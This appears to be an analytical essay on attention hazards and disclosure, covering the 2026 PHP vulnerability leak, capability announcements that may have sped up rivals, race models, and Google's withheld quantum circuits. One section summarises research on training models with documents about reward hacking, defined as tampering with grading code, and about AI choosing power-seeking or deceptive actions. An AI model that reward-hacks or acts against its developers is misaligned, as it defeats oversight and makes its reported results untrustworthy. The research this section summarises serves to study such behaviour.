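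A much larger audience soon got a similar hint when rumors reached social media around October 19 and the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating the next afternoon. Calif, the firm whose researcher had reported the problem in August, then mistakenly published a video of its attack working against several targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and The PHP Foundation believed these copies sped up others' attempts to build an attack, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

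Many people expected serious attacks, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21. In an interview for Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, warned that anyone could now turn a patch into a working attack much faster than before. Chainguard's early release added to the worry because it came more than six hours before the official one, so attackers could study the repaired software while most users were still waiting for it.

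Attempts did follow quickly. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) covers requests to decoy servers that the security firm runs to attract attackers. The first request shaped like an attack arrived at 21:57 UTC on October 20, about seven hours after the catalogue numbers began to spread and 16 hours before the patch. But over the first 48 hours, the relevant requests came from only nine addresses. The decoys could record attempts but could not show whether an attack would have worked.

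The Foundation monitored the supposed attacks that circulated on the evening of October 20 and found none that worked. Dusch checked several screenshots posted as proof and found that those attacks worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP. Lorenc maintained that other security companies had confirmed real attacks by that night. Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, replied that they had seen only people probing and trying.

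Only the days before the patch provide much evidence about the effect of attention, and that evidence is mixed. A capable defender with only a hint succeeded overnight, but a crowd of outsiders with a hint, two catalogue numbers and a leaked video produced no attack that the Foundation could confirm. Most of the outsiders presumably had less skill, worse tools or less persistence, though anyone with a working attack would have had good reason to keep it secret.

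According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempt on October 17, too early for the public leak to explain it. Independent discovery remains possible, but the embargo eventually covered close to 100 vendors, by Adermann's count, so someone entrusted with the secret may also have leaked it.

### After the PHP patches

Anyone could read the details once the patches came out on October 21, and Arghire reported that mass activity began shortly afterward. By the morning of October 26, one laboratory's decoys and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The busiest hour of the episode came that morning, and 171 of the addresses had moved on from probing to sending code.

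Yet as of October 26 nobody had publicly reported mass exploitation. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, had captured 35 attacks that succeeded in running commands, but on a decoy he had deliberately made easy to attack. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, withdrew its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

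A skilled attacker could certainly use the flaws. Trail of Bits, a security company, had built but not released an attack that its chief executive described as "production-grade". On October 28, two days after the quiet assessment, Corvin reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries. This was the campaign in which attackers compromised 24 firewalls. If the attribution is right, a capable group succeeded while most other attackers were still sending requests that failed. That pattern fits the skill argument better than the fear that AI had made every attacker equally dangerous.

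Later coverage did not settle how bad the episode had been. A November 4 headline on *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described an attack that "ravages servers". A month later, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted.

Low damage would not prove that the alarm was a mistake, because the alarm led site owners to shut down websites and install updates. Cloudflare and other companies that filter web traffic had also received advance notice so that they could block attacks on sites that had not updated. The attention drew both attackers and defenders to PHP in the same week, so it is hard to say what either would have done without the other.

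### AI models as readers

Public warnings about AI now reach AI models as well as people, because developers train language models on huge quantities of text from the internet. Some of that text describes how AI systems might deceive people or seek power. If a model learns from it how AI systems behave, warnings could make the behavior they describe more likely.

Researchers at Anthropic tested a version of this in a 2025 note, *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu and colleagues). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, for example by tampering with the code that checks the answer. The researchers wrote two sets of artificial documents, one describing Claude, Anthropic's model, as often reward hacking and the other describing it as never doing so. The documents contained general statements and no examples for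 a model to imitate.

The first set roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking in the largest model studied. The share of the model's written reasoning samples that discussed how to obtain reward also rose, from under 1% to several percent. The second set lowered the rate of reward hacking. A model can therefore pick up a tendency from descriptions of it, without demonstrations.

The larger set, though, was about 112 million words long, equal to 56,000 articles of 2,000 words each. Most of the change had appeared by about 40% of the way through, but even that is far more text than any group of people would write about one danger. Anthropic's standard training in being helpful, honest and harmless then removed the whole increase, within the margin of error.

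Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, examined the same question from the start of training. They built four versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion parameters), changing only what the training text contained about AI. They then gave each version 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the two was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes, or involved similar behavior such as deception.

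The table shows how often each version picked the misaligned action before any further training. The first results column covers scenarios that matched the added documents, and the second covers scenarios with no matching documents.

| Training text | Matching scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
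| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The third row comes closest to testing warnings, and it shows a small effect. Documents about misbehaving AI made up about 1% of that version's training text, with an average of 2,780 documents for each matching scenario. They raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on those scenarios and did not raise it on the others. One more essay about a danger that many people have already described would presumably have an effect too small to measure.

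The second row looks worse for public discussion, since removing most writing about AI cut misaligned choices by nearly a third on the matching scenarios and by nearly half on the others. But the filter removed about 9% of the main training text, including both general writing about AI and stories about evil machines. The result does not show how much of the difference came from warnings, fiction or ordinary news about AI.

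Before release, developers train models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this training, the version trained on extra stories of misbehavior did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has learned it clearly. The version trained on extra stories of good behavior still chose the misaligned action much less often than the ordinary version (9% of the time against 34%) when both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

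Choosing between two written options is very different from acting on a plan, and larger models may not learn the same way. These experiments also used large numbers of documents about familiar dangers, so they don't show how much a model would learn from a single document. That question matters more for an individual author, whose detailed account of a previously undescribed danger might be a model's only source for the idea.

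For familiar dangers, a developer worried about what its next model will read can change the training text, which is much easier than persuading the rest of the world to stop writing about AI. Adding stories of well-behaved AI worked much better than filtering out writing about AI, and lowered the models' average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

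## Whether capability announcements have sped up rivals

Rival AI developers already have much of what would-be attackers lack, including skilled staff, money and enormous numbers of chips. They may still doubt that a particular line of research will work, and a competitor's announcement can remove that doubt. The announcement then brings forward any dangers from the next generation of models, and it may lead all developers to spend less time on safety. People often blame announcements for speeding up AI, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate by how much.

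### GPT-3 and the companies that followed

Ben Cottier made the most careful attempt in 2022, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He studied nine language models, starting with GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. (DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company but ran its own research.)

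To reach that figure, Cottier first estimated how early GPT-3 arrived, because an unexpected model can do more to change other people's plans. He combined three estimates of when the field would have expected a model trained with that much computing power.

| Basis for the estimate | Months GPT-3 was ahead | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The average trend in computing power used for training, drawn in five different ways | 25 | 30% |
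| The trend for language models, allowing for the fact that models often used ten times more than the trend | 2 | 50% |
| A researcher's remark that GPT-3 probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9

or about 11 months. Cottier put ten months of uncertainty on either side of each estimate and got a combined 90% range of five to 17 months. He conceded that the range should probably be wider, because two of the estimates rely on the same data.

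The result depends heavily on the weights, which he chose using his own judgment. Equal weights would give 13 months. Dropping the average trend, which he thought probably gave too late a date, would give about five months.

He then lowered his estimate from 11 months to six, partly because the trend did not fully reflect the leading companies' growing interest in large language models since 2018. A former Google engineer, Iulia Turc, had also told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. He widened the range because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning. The six-month figure is therefore one rough estimate adjusted by another, and the remark about GPT-3 pushing other laboratories supports both.

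The best direct evidence is a comment from Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on DeepMind's Gopher model. He told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". He also said colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he joined DeepMind in October 2019, more than half a year before OpenAI announced GPT-3. So the announcement didn't start the work at DeepMind, but it seems to have helped the people who wanted to do more of it.

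A review of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis, quotes a passage about how he and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as driven by engineering. The reviewer thinks DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated the benefits of scale around 2019.

The dates of later models fit a modest speedup. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 announcement. The South Korean company Naver was the first outside OpenAI to make a comparable model public, a year after the announcement. Meta's deliberate copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, took 23 months. Cottier thought these gaps were long enough that most of the projects could have begun after GPT-3, so he doubted that multiple discovery (groups reaching the same result independently) played a large part.

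### What drew the attention to GPT-3

OpenAI had tried to avoid drawing attention to GPT-3. It delayed the paper by about four months, by Cottier's estimate, and a staff member told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the delay was partly meant to slow progress toward more general AI. The authors deliberately made the paper dull and discussed the model's weaknesses, and OpenAI skipped the blog post it normally published with big results.

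This worked for about six weeks. Worldwide searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% or 2% of their peak until July 11, 2020. Then people with early access began posting demonstrations, and searches peaked in the week of July 19. Shevlane found that the posts with the most engagement showed GPT-3 writing software that worked, which was much easier to appreciate than the tables in a research paper.

However, specialists at Google and DeepMind could read the paper on the day it came out, so the public's six weeks of quiet are little evidence of how those specialists reacted. Cottier could not tell whether the push came from insider gossip, the paper or the excitement in July.

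Cottier's six-month estimate is limited as evidence about attention hazards because it also includes the effect of published technical information. The paper described how OpenAI built the model, and in January 2020 the company had published research on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, more computing power and greater size. A bare statement that OpenAI had built an impressive language model would presumably have had a smaller effect.

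A lack of computing power slowed rivals most, followed by a lack of expertise. Every successful project needed roughly $1 million to $10 million worth of computing. Cottier estimated that computing made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries, with a 90% range of 64% to 98%. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, failed to replicate GPT-3 because it could not get enough chips. Only organizations with teams of ten or more succeeded.

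Yet Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that made development easier or more likely, ahead of donated computing power and free software. The two findings are consistent if publicity mattered mainly to organizations that could already afford the chips. The effect on the race probably came from a few dozen people who controlled large budgets, out of the millions who saw the demonstrations.

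The same announcement might have less effect on rivals today. The leading companies are already convinced that larger training runs are worthwhile, and they watch one another closely. An announcement about something they have not yet tried could still change their plans, and they now have far more computing power to redirect to it.

### Warnings that recruited builders

Some people think that warnings about AI have done more to speed it up than any product announcement. On February 3, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do. Yudkowsky is a writer who has spent much of his career arguing that such AI could kill everyone. Altman credited him with getting many people interested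 in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when few took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman may not have been entirely sincere. He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggested he might have been trolling Yudkowsky, who had said he wept over the founding of OpenAI. The head of an AI company also benefits from giving its harshest critic some of the responsibility.

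Other evidence supports part of the claim. Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at Yudkowsky's annual conference and secured his backing for DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people. A New York Times history of the period, republished by ABS News Service as *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), describes how the people most afraid of AI decided they should be the ones to build it, and how distrust among them then fueled the competition.

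It is much less clear that the warnings themselves did this. Thiel was already paying for the conference, so he had heard the ideas before he met Hassabis there. Hassabis gained an introduction, which a conference on a harmless subject could also have provided. Thiel also liked DeepMind partly because it was an unfashionable investment. According to the *Book review*, he had stopped investing by late 2012 because the field had become too expensive and mainstream. If so, other investors became interested only a couple of years after he did.

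The size of the effect is also unknown. People in the AI safety community have guessed that the community's influence brought advanced AI forward by between about six months and five years or more, without a method even as rough as Cottier's. Those who favor a small number point out that researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun would have worked on neural networks anyway, and that demand for video games would have kept making suitable chips cheaper. Progress might then have been faster after a later start, because the first people to try large models would have had better hardware. Those who favor a large number reply that companies with no interest in AGI might not have spent millions of dollars on experiments that looked eccentric at the time.

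Warnings could also give people a motive to build AI that an ordinary product launch does not. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will be enormously powerful, and that careless people are about to build it, has a reason to build it first. Leaving out technical details cannot prevent this, because the reader is responding to the stakes.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In July 2017, China's government published a plan to make the country the world's leading center for AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians.

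Some of the dates cast doubt on the idea that AlphaGo led China to adopt a national AI plan. The Chinese government had already listed AI among its priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, eight months before the match, and issued a three-year plan for AI in May 2016. AlphaGo's win over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 probably came too late to prompt the national strategy, which officials would have needed more than two months to draft and approve. By then they could also read the AI research strategy that the White House had published in October 2016. AlphaGo may well have made the plan larger or more urgent, as the two professors believed, without being the reason China had one.

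The match was also much more than a statement about a capability. Millions of people watched it, the game has deep cultural importance in China, and DeepMind had described its methods in a scientific journal two months earlier. A government plan also does not necessarily speed up research. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that later alarmed American companies most, came from a company financed by a hedge fund.

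### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a better example of a model whose developer may have learned from a rival's announcement which approach to pursue. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for good answers) to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and did not publish its training method, but it did publish charts showing that o1's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. A rival could learn from the charts that the approach worked and would keep improving with more computing power.

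DeepSeek previewed a model similar to o1 ten weeks after o1 came out, and released R1 on January 20, 2025, just over four months after o1. DeepSeek clearly paid attention to o1, since the R1 paper credited the o1 models with being the first to gain from longer reasoning and used o1 as the standard of comparison.

But DeepSeek had also been working on many of the techniques behind R1. In February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, it published the reinforcement learning method that it later used to train R1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Alibaba and Google also released reasoning models before the end of 2024, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced one on the same day as R1. The appearance of so many similar models in four months could mean that these companies were responding to o1, or that they were already close to building such models.

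It is also hard to say when the attention began. A rumor in November 2023 about an OpenAI project called Q* had already led people to suspect that the company had made progress on reasoning. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. If that is true, the outputs would have given DeepSeek much more information than an announcement alone.

The most plausible account is that DeepSeek learned from o1 which of several promising ideas deserved most of its chips. That could have saved months, but to check this, an outsider would need to know when DeepSeek began the project and what else it was considering.

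### Comparing the dates

The best simple test is to compare when the rival did the work with when the announcement came out. An announcement cannot have caused a discovery the rival had already made. If the discovery came later, the announcement may have caused it, but the rival may also have made it because both groups drew on the same published research and had similar tools.

Dates can help show whether an announcement sped up a rival's work, as in a case from October 2026. On October 26, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every method of solving the 3-SAT problem needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of logical conditions, each involving three variables. OpenAI's AI found a faster method. Anthropic then published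 its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release.

Anthropic made its discovery ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement could not have prompted the discovery, although the publication dates alone suggest that Anthropic followed OpenAI. The announcement may still have prompted Anthropic to publish when it did.

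Although the dates rule out one announcement as the cause, a general excitement that had been building for months may still have contributed to the two discoveries. Both companies had been using their models on famous open problems, and each had seen the other's earlier successes. Rumors could also have passed between them before October 16.

Other work in the same episode clearly did depend on the announcement. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the release, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). They had the full proof to work from, so this shows how quickly experts can build on details, but not how quickly they would have moved if OpenAI had said only that the hypothesis was false.

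Discovery dates usually come from the company that wants the credit. A company can make its date easier to check by publishing a cryptographic hash of the result before anyone else announces it, as Anthropic did for some of the software flaws Mythos Preview found. For a large project, the starting date and budget matter more than the completion date. DeepMind's work on language models passes the test for multiple discovery if judged by its starting date, but only the company's spending and staffing would show the "organizational push" after GPT-3.

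The famous cases probably make the average effect of capability announcements on rivals look larger than it is, because people remember the announcements that rivals appeared to follow and nobody keeps a list of the ones they ignored.

### A model of teams that cut corners

A race may also lead developers to take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

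- **Capability (x).** Each team's ability to build AI is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners.
- **Safety (s).** Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete).
- **Score (x − s).** Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
- **Disaster (1 − s).** The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
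- **Enmity (e).** A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, with e = 1 and μ = 2. If each team knows only its own capability, its best strategy is to set safety at half its capability. The stronger team sets safety at 0.75 and wins, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

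Now suppose that both teams' capabilities are public. The weaker team would rather risk a disaster than lose, so it is willing to drop its precautions to zero, which would give it a score of 1.3. To stay level, the stronger team can keep only 0.2 of safety, the size of its lead, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

Public knowledge can also make things safer. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, the stronger team would lead by 1.2. It could take complete precautions and still win, so the chance of disaster would be zero. With private information, it would not know how far ahead it was, so it would still choose 0.75 and the chance of disaster would stay at 25%.

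The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to average the chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

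In the top row, making the capabilities public raises the danger by about eight percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues summarized their result as the danger increasing the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. They later add that public information is safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the bottom row. The danger is always lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own.

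The row with three teams may matter more for real announcements. Adding one competitor raises the danger by 17 points if capabilities are private and 11 points if they are public. Both increases are larger than the effect of disclosure in any row where disclosure does harm. The number of teams is fixed in the model, but an impressive announcement can bring in new ones. If GPT-3 or o1 made the race more dangerous, it may be mainly because they led more organizations to enter it or spend heavily on it.

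In the model, teams cannot learn methods from each other, make agreements or change their capabilities, and the best score always wins. Its percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations but not for forecasting.

### When openness makes a race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the best score always wins. Their model has two states competing for a powerful military technology, and luck plays a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 wins is

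exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one from 2013.

A state gains more by cutting corners in a decisive race, where a small gain in speed can settle the outcome. Two states that learn they are close in such a race therefore have a strong reason to drop their precautions. If luck mostly decides the winner, the same gain in speed is not worth a greater chance of disaster.

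Public information is therefore safer than private information in less decisive races, where the benefit of weak states learning that they are far behind outweighs the harm of close rivals learning that they are close. It becomes more dangerous when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, secrecy is safer above m = 6, though its advantage may be small. With the same values, the 2013 formulas for a perfectly decisive race give a 49% chance of disaster whether capabilities are public or private.

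They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end, or when the next version only improves on the last. By that reasoning, openness about AI capabilities made more sense in 2015 than it does now that companies are closely matched and improving similar systems.

An announcement might also change how decisive the race appears. The scaling laws and GPT-3 suggested that spending more on computing would reliably buy better performance, which is close to what a high m means. The model cannot capture this effect because m is fixed and known to everyone, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress could add to the danger.

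Both models also imply that rivals knowing their own capabilities is never safer than their knowing nothing. Rivals with similar AI systems can learn their own capabilities from a capability announcement.

### Sputnik, missiles and ChatGPT

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases, which fit it only partly. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority. After the launch he made it urgent, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. This fits the prediction that a public demonstration speeds up a rival that is close behind. The short gap also shows that the American program was already well advanced.

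The missile race shows the danger of a claim that nobody can check. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed the country was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information might have prevented the buildup. But the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so mistaken beliefs can't have been the only cause.

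AI companies sometimes hope to discourage rivals too. In October 2022 Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about a step he thought would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email, quoted in Willison (2026), came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a low-key message that called it an early demonstration. Google reportedly treated the launch as an emergency, and investors put billions of dollars into competing companies. ChatGPT's success influenced rivals and investors far more than the wording of the announcement did. Its effect on funding was the opposite of what Altman had hoped for.

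A developer who expects an announcement to calm the race needs good reason to think that its rivals are far behind and will believe that they are. The December 2026 cryptography announcements showed that Anthropic and OpenAI were close together, so neither had a rival that was far behind.

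## Checking whether silence would last

Withholding a method protects people only while it stays secret, so a developer has to judge whether it is likely to stay secret for as long as defenders need. The clearest recent test comes from quantum computing. In March 2026, Google announced a way for a future quantum computer to break a common type of encryption with far fewer computing resources, and proved that the method existed without revealing it. An outside researcher published a similar method about two months later.

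### Google's hidden circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, software updates and most cryptocurrencies. A large enough quantum computer could break it with Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, but nobody has built one. How hard an attack is depends mainly on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates it needs. The number of logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, determines how big the machine has to be. The number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive type of operation, largely determines how long the attack takes.

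Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that an attack would need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier low-gate design needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits.

Google's researchers had published their circuits, the detailed sequences of operations, for attacking another type of encryption, but they withheld the circuits for this attack. Craig Gidney, who found the improvement, explained the worry in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He thought it unlikely but possible that a machine capable of the attack would exist within years, and some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their encryption in time. Publishing the circuits could then help attackers more than defenders.

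The team still wanted to publish figures for what an attack requires, because people who overestimate the requirements may put off moving to post-quantum encryption. But figures without evidence could also do damage, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, and even a false claim that somebody could soon break it might hurt its owners. The team therefore backed its figures with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else about it.

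### What the proof revealed

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives a simple example of a zero-knowledge proof. A program adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. Anyone can use the proof to check that the program ran correctly, without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google's secret input was a circuit for "point addition", the step in the attack that uses the most computing resources. A public program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates. The program generated the inputs from the circuit, which made it very hard for Google to tailor a faulty circuit to the test. The proof showed that a circuit of the stated size had passed the test.

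The cost of the whole attack follows from simple arithmetic. The attack performs 28 point additions, each of which also needs about 197,000 gates to look up values in a table. For the version with fewer qubits, that gives

28 × (2,700,000 + 197,000) ≈ 81 million gates

which is below the published limit of 90 million.

Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof revealed two general features of their design, but earlier designs had used both. The announcement around the proof revealed more, because other researchers could learn from it which problem to work on, what computing resources would be enough and whose earlier papers to read.

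The proof was also only as reliable as the program behind it. Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a forged proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The circuit actually used nearly six million Toffoli gates, but an invalid code for each one made the program perform the operation without counting it. A second bug let the circuit erase information, which real quantum gates cannot do. The forgery passed Google's own check. Google repaired the program, and the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims, but for two weeks anyone who had found them could have forged proof of a frightening breakthrough.

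An AI developer could use a similar proof only where a program can check the result. For example, the developer might prove that a model had found a working attack on a particular piece of software. It could not prove in this way that a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, because no program can check that.

### How the secret came out

At the start of June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published complete circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026). The circuits needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

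In a later public contest, *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), more than 100 people working with AI agents competed to minimize the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates. By July 26 their best score was less than half of Google's. The contest problem was slightly easier than the one a real attack would have to solve, so the organizers also built a version suited to an attack. The table shows the resources each design needs for one point addition.

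| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest design, adapted for an attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The last row is only roughly comparable with the others, because Long and colleagues counted resources differently and their circuit gave a wrong answer on about 0.2% of inputs.

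Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, mainly because his own group had already published the key technique. Most of the resources needed for point addition go to a type of multiplication. In October 2025, the group had described a way to do this multiplication with less memory, as part of a different quantum algorithm. The technique runs Euclid's method for finding common divisors, records the choices made along the way as a string of bits, and then replays them on another pair of numbers. Schrottenloher took his main idea from that paper. Gidney wrote that anyone only had to read the group's earlier work and "put two and two together".

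He gave three more reasons to expect this kind of secrecy to fail, even without a revealing earlier paper.

- **Refusing to share draws a crowd.** This is the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws more attention to it. (The singer Barbra Streisand sued over a photograph of her house in 2003 and made it famous.) Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thought wide attention could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred. He called the contest a direct consequence of Google's paper.
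- **Knowing that a solution exists helps people find it.** Gidney's example is George Dantzig, a student who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Dantzig only believed that there were solutions, but the belief was enough to make him keep trying.
- **The proof shows whom to coerce.** Anyone willing to use threats or violence to get the method learns exactly who has it. Gidney thought that publishing such a proof would be "idiotic" in a world where capable quantum computers already existed.

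The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made a similar prediction in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, when Google announced its result. He doubted that the proof would help much, since other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew one existed. A reader replied that in 2017, somebody had reconstructed an attack on another encryption system within a week of an announcement that withheld the details.

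### Should Google have published openly?

Gidney concluded that the benefits of the proof were negligible and that "we should just publish openly". This case is limited evidence for his view, because the earlier paper had already revealed the technique. Nobody knows how long the secret would have lasted if outsiders had needed to invent the technique themselves.

It is also unclear how much the announcement contributed. Schrottenloher had already co-written another paper on reducing the resources needed for the same attack, according to PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). A Chinese team published a different, memory-saving design within days of Google's announcement, too soon for the announcement to have prompted it. If Schrottenloher would have found his circuits anyway, complete silence would not have lasted either. If the announcement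 set him to work, saying nothing might have given Google more time. Both possibilities count against announcing a result and hiding the method, but the first favors publishing everything and the second favors publishing nothing.

Gidney also seems to underrate the benefits. Two months before anyone published a circuit, defenders got figures they could plan with, and they did not need the circuit to start replacing their encryption. But full publication would have given them the same figures with better evidence and without a crisis over a forged proof.

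Hiding the circuits protected very little. Nobody had a machine that could run them, and the secret lasted only two months, not nearly long enough to matter when somebody does. Google's own deadline for moving to post-quantum encryption is 2029, and the deadline in US guidance for replacing digital signatures in sensitive federal systems is 2031, so the secret had to last three to five years to cover the move.

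### The case for withholding

Google officially favored secrecy more than Gidney did. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other research teams to withhold attack details too. Babbush and colleagues argued that security researchers already accept long disclosure delays for flaws that are hard to repair, such as those in hardware, and that this flaw was certainly hard to repair. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization* reported that Justin Drake, who co-wrote the Google paper, later called the affair "academic censorship with ZK".

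Aaronson first thought of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how little uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the result. The security experts he most respected rejected the comparison. They said that their field had decades of experience with this question, and that the answer was to publish.

PostQuantum's *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (2026), by the consultant Marin Ivezic, agrees that openness is better for defenders but predicts that company lawyers and security officials will conclude from Google's experience that *partial* disclosure failed. A laboratory that says nothing attracts no attention and gives nobody a target. Ivezic sells advice on quantum security and admits that the rumors of withheld results that prompted the article are unverified, but his argument does not depend on them.

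He also gives two examples of secrets that lasted. IBM discovered a powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Academics rediscovered it only in the late 1980s. The British intelligence agency GCHQ invented public-key encryption in the early 1970s and revealed this only in 1997.

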